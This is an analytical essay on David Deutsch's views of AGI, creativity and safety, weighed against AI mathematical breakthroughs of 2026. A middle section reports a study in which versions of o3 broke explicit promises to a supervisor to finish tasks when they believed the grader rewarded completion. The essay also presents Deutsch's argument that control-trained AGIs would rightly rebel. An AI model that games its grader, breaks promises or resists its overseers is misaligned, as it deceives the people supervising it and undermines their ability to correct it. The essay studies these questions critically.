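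The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) ran its own research system on an unreleased Anthropic model and had a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on the third day. The proof extends ideas from several human mathematicians. Staff then set the system to work on related problems, and it improved the result twice. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, explain the proof to other experts in four main steps and show how each connects to earlier work. Anthropic's public models helped them write the explanation. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, thinks humans would very likely have found a proof within some years.

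#### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's model, Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and that independent mathematicians had confirmed it with several proof-checking programs by the next day.

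Alpöge chose the general approach and the problem, which had fascinated him since childhood. Mathematicians proved a simpler relative of the hypothesis long ago. In one proof, Sergei Stepanov used a function that equals zero several times over at each point he wanted to count. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. Alpöge steered the work towards a setting where something similar might be possible, and he and Claude looked for a substitute by linking theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude suggested using √X links to study the primes up to X, or 100 links for the primes up to 10,000. Alpöge says this is the suggestion that will astonish other mathematicians, and that Claude was far ahead of him by the end.

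He released only the Lean version because he hadn't yet mastered all the mathematics in it. Mathematicians are now trying to understand the proof. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes hundreds of them crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear about it.

#### VP ≠ VNP

In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant asked how much harder it is to compute the permanent of a square table of numbers than its determinant. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with n rows, both are sums of n! products, which is about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products when n is 20. A known shortcut finds the determinant in roughly n³ steps, or about 8,000 when n is 20. Nobody had found a comparable shortcut for the permanent or proved that there wasn't one.

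On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-generated proof that no such shortcut exists. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that, in Anthropic's version, the number of additions and multiplications must grow at least as fast as 2 to the power (log n)^(4/3), up to a constant in the exponent. This eventually exceeds any fixed power of n. If we leave out that constant and write n as 2ᵏ, then nᶜ is 2 to the power ck and the bound is 2 to the power k^(4/3), which is larger once k exceeds c³.

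Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says that both proofs use a difficult "compression" step and then diagonalization, the old technique of constructing something that differs from every item on a list. Neither uses Geometric Complexity Theory, the research programme mathematicians had developed to attack this question. So the AIs combined an old technique with a new step instead of following the experts' approach.

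### Finding, explaining and choosing

These results refute both the claim that machines can't find new knowledge and Deutsch's prediction about the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge helped, but Deutsch had also ruled out "anything like it", and the Aaronson–Ambainis proof seems to have needed less human guidance.

The new ideas are harder to dismiss as mixtures of old ones. According to Williams, the mathematician Terence Tao told Patel in March that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, written before the November proofs, points out that earlier AI results hadn't required an extensive new theory, but counts the discovery of unexpected connections as a form of creativity. Deutsch told Naval that Darwin gave a new meaning to the existing words "evolution",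 "natural" and "selection". If that was creative, the fact that Claude used theta lifts invented by other people doesn't show that its ideas weren't.

The machines also guess and look for mistakes. In its first attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, in August, Claude found a new result about the share of zeros that lie where the hypothesis predicts. Scientific American reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 copies of itself vet the work. According to Anthropic, the copies searched for counterexamples and proved the result again from scratch. This looks much like Popper's conjecture and criticism, although the problem stayed fixed.

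It is less clear whether machines can explain what they find. Lean can certify that 17 million lines are correct without explaining why the primes behave as they do. In October, OpenAI's AI proved the unique games conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a "completely new bizarre code" but is so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. When she asked OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra about one part, it pieced together an answer from statements all over the paper.

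People have done much of the explaining so far. Three computer scientists recently found a method for connecting the points of a network at the lowest total cost that is as fast as possible, up to a constant factor. Aaronson quotes them as saying that AI generated all the main ideas, which they then verified, simplified and clarified. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that theorems and proofs are only the residue of mathematics, and that its real product is human understanding. But Blanc and colleagues understood the Aaronson–Ambainis proof well enough to explain it to others, so an AI had put something in it to understand. That makes it hard to maintain that machines can't create explanations of any kind. A theory of quantum gravity, however, would explain something in the physical world, as the tilt of the Earth's axis explains the seasons, and none of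 these proofs does.

The claim that machines can't choose their own problems hasn't been refuted, mostly because few people have tested it. Human mathematicians had posed all three of the November problems years earlier. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that OpenAI says most of its October results came from a single prompt to a single agent. This shows impressive independence in solving a problem, but a person still wrote the prompt.

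A benchmark called TasteVal has the same limit. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 476*, reports that its designers define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. They measured only the last two, on problems they had chosen in advance. The best model used computing power about 2.3 times as effectively as human experts did, at roughly a thirtieth of the cost. The August attempt on the Riemann hypothesis is closer to an exception, because Claude returned with a different result from the one requested and offered to write it up as a paper. But its human supervisor had chosen the subject and kept telling it to continue.

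Fortnow doubts that AI can get much further on the hardest questions by itself. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he wrote that the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. He repeated in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that he doesn't expect AI to settle it soon. He admits he didn't foresee AI finding proofs at all, so his doubts deserve some caution.

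It would be difficult to test directly whether a model can choose its own problems. If engineers tell it to pick any problem, and it does, it has followed an instruction. Deutsch noticed this difficulty in the 2019 essay, where he imagines a school that teaches compulsory disobedience and gives extra credit to pupils who don't turn up. He once ordered ChatGPT to disobey him, and it tried to obey. A milder version of the problem arises with human researchers, since many doctoral students start with a question from their supervisor and nobody doubts that they can think. A model would be evidence against Deutsch's view if it left one problem for another that it judged more important, and could defend the choice with reasons that its engineers hadn't supplied.

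## Would AGIs be people, and would that make them safe?

Deutsch thinks an AGI would be a person, and so no more dangerous than a human. He expects rights and a place in society to keep most AGIs peaceful. He also thinks trying to control their minds would turn some of them into enemies.

### The case against control by reward

In the 2019 essay, Deutsch starts from Popper's view that conjecture and criticism are the only way to create explanations. If this is right, every thinker must use them, whatever it is made of. To understand any such thinker, we would have to ask about its culture, morals and disobedience, as we would with a human. So Deutsch calls all of them "people".

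Programmers often train an AI by reinforcement learning. The program tries something, a grader scores the result, and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. Deutsch doesn't object to training a chess engine or Siri this way, because neither has a mind to harm. But he says that a stream of imposed rewards and punishments would be "poison" to an AGI, as it is to human creativity. He thinks building an AGI that couldn't help playing chess would be as wrong as raising a child to be unable to choose another life.

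Deutsch supports this with an account of prehistory. People with minds like ours lived for hundreds of thousands of years and invented almost nothing. He thinks their cultures trained children so thoroughly to win rewards and avoid punishments that, as adults, they could no longer want anything new. An AGI trained this way would be like a slave or a victim of brainwashing. Such AGIs would have a right to rebel, and sooner or later some would.

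His remedy is to give AGIs full human rights and the same membership of an open society that humans have. He writes that AGIs could still be very dangerous, "exactly as humans are", and he expects some to be criminals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in the same book that nobody could punish a robot that keeps backup copies of itself. Deutsch replied that courts could fine it, and that a criminal who hides behind copies is like a gangster who sends other people to commit his crimes.

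He gave more detail to Naval in *The Deutsch Files III* (2024). An AGI would have to own its computer, because otherwise it wouldn't own its body. If it copied itself, the two copies would have to share that computer or buy another, so he doesn't expect their numbers to explode suddenly. Copies would also complicate elections, because in a country with 50 million voters, an AGI that could afford 50 million copies of itself could have as many votes as everyone else combined. Deutsch thinks goodwill can solve this, since children and foreign residents already have human rights without a vote. The cost of hardware may limit copying at first, but computing has been getting cheaper for decades, so that limit won't last.

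Many people would want to know whether an AGI could feel anything before they gave it rights. The psychologist Steven Pinker raised this question in a conversation that Walker published as *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. Pinker thought a machine might solve problems with "no one home" to suffer. Deutsch asked him to imagine replacing a brain's neurons with chips, one at a time. If the chips did the same work, the person would behave as before. Deutsch said that if the person's experience vanished anyway, experience would have to be something added to the computation, which he rejects as dualism. Pinker answered that feeling might depend on what brains are made of without being non-physical, and that no outside observer could tell whether it was there. So Deutsch's argument for rights depends on a disputed theory of consciousness as well as Popper's theory of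 knowledge.

### What nobody can prove about an AGI

Deutsch also says that nobody could prove in advance what an AGI will never think. The only way to find out would be to run it. If engineers could prove that a program could never have some idea, he wouldn't call it an AGI. This is partly a matter of definition, but it means that there can't be a mathematical guarantee about an AGI's thoughts.

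However, safety depends on what a system does. A crime novelist can plan a poisoning in detail and still be unlikely to poison anyone. In comments on his blog, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2022) said that an aligned AGI could think in any way a human can, because that is what makes it an AGI. He called Deutsch's argument weak and thought Deutsch was so taken with abstractions that he forgot practical problems. On this view, alignment would shape what an AGI wants and leave it free to think about anything.

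Deutsch would reply that an AGI's wants are ideas too, so it must be free to change them. But if it can change them, nobody can prove that an AGI with full rights and a kind upbringing will never decide to kill people. Engineers would still have reason to limit what it can do by itself, just as a bank may require two keys for its vault even if it trusts the manager.

### Evolving people by accident

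Deutsch's theory of prehistory explains why he told Patel that a simulation of human evolution would have no clear stopping point. To copy somebody making a fire, a child has to guess what each action is for, which takes creativity. If early people used all their creativity for copying, an observer would see each generation do what the last one did and might mistake them for animals.

If this went on for 200,000 years, with 25 years to a generation, it would span 8,000 generations. Researchers who waited for a striking invention before stopping the simulation would already have created thousands of generations of suffering people, and stopping it might kill those still alive.

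This relies on Deutsch's conjecture about how creativity evolved, which he defends mainly by saying he can't think of another way it could have happened. He allows that there may be other kinds of simulation. Designers could try to favour inventive individuals from the start, although he says nobody knows how to prevent a static culture from evolving. Still, the experiment could have so many victims that even a modest chance that he is right is a good reason not to run it.

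### Could a capable mind want anything at all?

According to the orthogonality thesis, a mind with any level of intelligence could pursue almost any goal. People usually cite this as a reason to fear AI, but Pinker used it to reassure. He said that human slaves wanted freedom, but a machine would care about it only if somebody had programmed it to, so it might serve happily forever.

Deutsch replied that a creative system can't be obedient, because nobody knows in advance which ideas a problem will require. If engineers in 1900 had wanted a machine to find new ways of generating electricity, they wouldn't have thought to let it study uranium, so it would never have invented nuclear power. Pinker accepted that the machine's knowledge should have no limits, but asked why its goals shouldn't be limited. Deutsch said the machine would have to choose whether to pursue steam, batteries or sunlight.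 It would need values to make that choice, and would get stuck if it couldn't change them.

This shows that a creative machine must be able to revise its plans, but not that it must question its final aim. An engineer who cares only about cheap electricity can give up steam for uranium without asking whether cheap electricity is worth having. Deutsch needs the stronger claim that nobody can protect one aim from criticism without damaging the rest of their thinking. Human history gives mixed evidence for that, since some people have done highly original work for a cause they never questioned.

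Deutsch had answered more fully when the writer Sam Harris interviewed him for *Surviving the Cosmos* (2016). He said that morality doesn't rest on a fixed basic goal. People are born with desires and immediately begin to revise them. Some choose never to have sex, and parachutists turn an inborn fear of heights into fun. He expected an AGI to start with human morality, because we have no other culture to give it, and to change that morality where it saw an improvement.

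If so, an AGI probably wouldn't remain fixed on making paperclips. But a mind that can revise its values can also make them worse. In Deutsch's own account of prehistory, creative people suppressed their children's creativity for thousands of generations.

Harris asked whether any deep principle rules out the nightmare case, and Deutsch said no. He said someone could even build a machine to maximise paperclips, because the institutions that would prevent it aren't perfect. Harris pointed out that this makes Deutsch's claim about safety much weaker than his claim about universal computers. Deutsch agreed that the claim about computers concerns what must be true, while the claim about safety concerns what we can achieve if we "play our cards right".

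### Would AGIs come to share human values?

Deutsch told Harris that it is "racist" to think AIs, by which he meant AGIs, are more dangerous than humans, and compared the fear to worries about wayward teenagers. Harris replied that teenagers who thought a million times faster than their parents would do almost 20,000 years of thinking in a week. Deutsch said that they would first have been only one year ahead, and people could have argued with them or learned from them then. At that speed, though, a year of thinking takes 32 seconds. His answer depends on humans keeping up. He expects slower versions of the technology to come first and people to use them on their own brains.

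Some of his followers go further. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, a forum post based on Deutsch's ideas, argues that a mind that surpassed us intellectually should surpass us morally too, because moral progress comes from better explanations. But understanding a value doesn't mean adopting it. Audible's notes for a December 2025 podcast episode quote an example from Zershaaneh Qureshi, a researcher at the organisation 80,000 Hours. A historian can know exactly why American slave owners thought slavery was justified without agreeing with them. An AGI might likewise understand human morality without adopting it.

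The same podcast released a conversation with Deutsch in February 2026, *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk*. About 70 of its 102 minutes are on values. According to the chapter list on Audible, the topics include whether an AGI's values would converge with ours, whether its starting values matter, and, for ten minutes, "the orthogonality thesis and Hitler". Hitler is a difficult case for anyone who thinks intelligence leads to decency. He was a universal explainer by Deutsch's definition, and he grew up in Europe long after the Enlightenment. But Deutsch told Patel at the start of the 2022 interview that AGIs, like humans, would be capable of "being good and evil".

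Deutsch relies on the idea that societies are good at raising decent people. He told Pinker that at most about one child in 100 million grows up to be a serious danger to society, or about 80 people in a world of 8 billion. He thinks we could do better with AGIs, because their makers would know they were doing something new and would have a stake in society's survival. But his estimate comes from human children, who are born with a need for affection and grow up slowly among adults who are stronger than they are, and nobody knows what the figure would be for minds without those advantages.

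The philosophers Ariela Tubert and Justin Tiehen agree with Deutsch about AGIs' freedom. According to Blackman, who interviewed them in *Existentialist Risk*, they argue that alignment is impossible because any AGI would be able to reject the values its makers gave it. If they are right, an AGI could also reject the values of an open society.

### Powerful systems that are not people

Deutsch's remedy applies only to people, and he says much less about systems that are powerful enough to do great harm but aren't people. He told Pinker that the safety of ordinary AI is a "boring" engineering problem, like the safety of driverless cars. The public decides whether the cars must kill 10 or 100 times fewer people than human drivers, and engineers then meet that standard. He compared an AGI safety researcher to a starship safety researcher, since nobody yet knows how either technology will work.

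But engineers can rely on a safety test only if a system that passes it will behave the same way afterwards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied one way this can fail. Two models can behave identically in training even if one pursues what its developers want and the other pursues whatever the grader rewards. To tell them apart, the researchers changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed.

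The researchers took early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents implying that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. They trained a second copy on documents implying the reverse. They used training because a capable model might disbelieve preferences stated in a prompt or recognise a test. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

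| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Højmark and colleagues saw a similar trend in 14 coding tests about harmless matters such as which quotation marks to use, though its strength varied. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, with no grader involved, the model's behaviour changed much less over the run. These results show that training for capability can produce a model whose honesty depends on what it predicts will earn a reward. They don't show how often a released model would break a promise, because companies add safety training before release.

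Deutsch's idea of ordinary engineering doesn't fit this case well, because nobody programmed o3 to prioritize the grader. Volkswagen's diesel cars also behaved better during emissions tests, but engineers had written software to make them do so.

The result also supports part of what Deutsch says about reward. In the 2019 essay, he insists that fear of punishment isn't the main reason moral agents keep promises, and he describes prehistoric people whose only aim was to win rewards and avoid punishments. The late version of o3 looks rather like them. But he doesn't think such a program is a person, so he would have no reason to offer it rights.

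Deutsch is also calm because he thinks a mind forced to pursue a single goal becomes worse at dealing with surprises. He may be right, but AI systems have recently solved very hard problems in mathematics while pursuing goals that people set for them. A program much less creative than a person may still be creative enough to be dangerous.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests a policy that doesn't depend on deciding who is a person. Developers would give AIs what they want when that is easy to provide, and withhold it if the AIs are caught acting dangerously. For example, they could give high scores to a model that wants them. The model would then have less to gain from working against its developers, and this would partly meet any moral obligations we have to it. Deutsch would presumably accept this for a tool, but see it as another form of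 control by reward if used on an AGI.

### Leaky laboratories, cheap bombs and Bostrom's urn

Patel also asked about the risks of dangerous things that aren't people. Deutsch wanted laboratories to be made safer before they did more gain-of-function research, and compared this to making plastic hoses less leaky before pumping chemicals through them. He thought the most likely leak was an infected worker walking out of the front door, so improving a laboratory's culture might have to be part of the next experiment.

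Somebody could use the same reasoning to argue that AI companies should learn to detect reward-seeking before they train stronger models. But Deutsch is wary of regulating AGI. He told Naval that the right program might run on the computer he already owns, and that limits on computing power could stop him from working on it. If an AGI could run on a computer like his, such limits also wouldn't prevent somebody else from building one.

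Patel also asked what will happen when a new bomb costs $60,000. Deutsch pointed to plagues and asteroids, which threaten people less than they once did. He said that even a deliberate nuclear war would cause vast suffering but would not end civilisation, because there would be survivors and they would resolve never to do it again.

This leaves out the falling price of weapons. Cheaper technology may make an attack more likely, though it doesn't make an asteroid more likely to hit the Earth. If there are 80 seriously dangerous people in the world, hardly any of them could pay a billion dollars for a weapon, but many could find $60,000. Deutsch has to assume that defences will improve at least as quickly as weapons get cheaper.

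His reply to Nick Bostrom's urn makes a similar assumption. If every draw carries the same risk p of a black ball, the chance of disaster within n draws is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each draw has a 0.1% risk of producing a black ball, the chance of drawing at least one in 1,000 draws is about 63%. But Deutsch thinks each white ball removes some of the black ones. Suppose the risk starts at 0.1% and halves with every draw. The total risk is then at most 0.1% + 0.05% + 0.025% and so on, which never exceeds 0.2%, however long people go on inventing things.

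But the risk also has to fall fast enough. If it is 0.1% on the first draw, half that on the second, a third of the original on the third, and so on, the chance of disaster within 1,000 draws is only about 0.75%, but the risks add up without limit, so disaster is eventually certain. Deutsch hopes for progress that never ends, which requires the risk to fall faster than this.

Some white balls may also add black ones to the urn. People have used molecular biology to develop new vaccines and new ways to make a virus more dangerous. Deutsch admitted that his view isn't a law of nature and that the next ball could be black. He would probably object to the percentages, since he told Pinker that the probability of such a disaster is unknowable. But even without the true figures, the sums show how quickly knowledge would have to make the world safer to justify his optimism, and he gave Patel no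 reason to think that it does so quickly enough.
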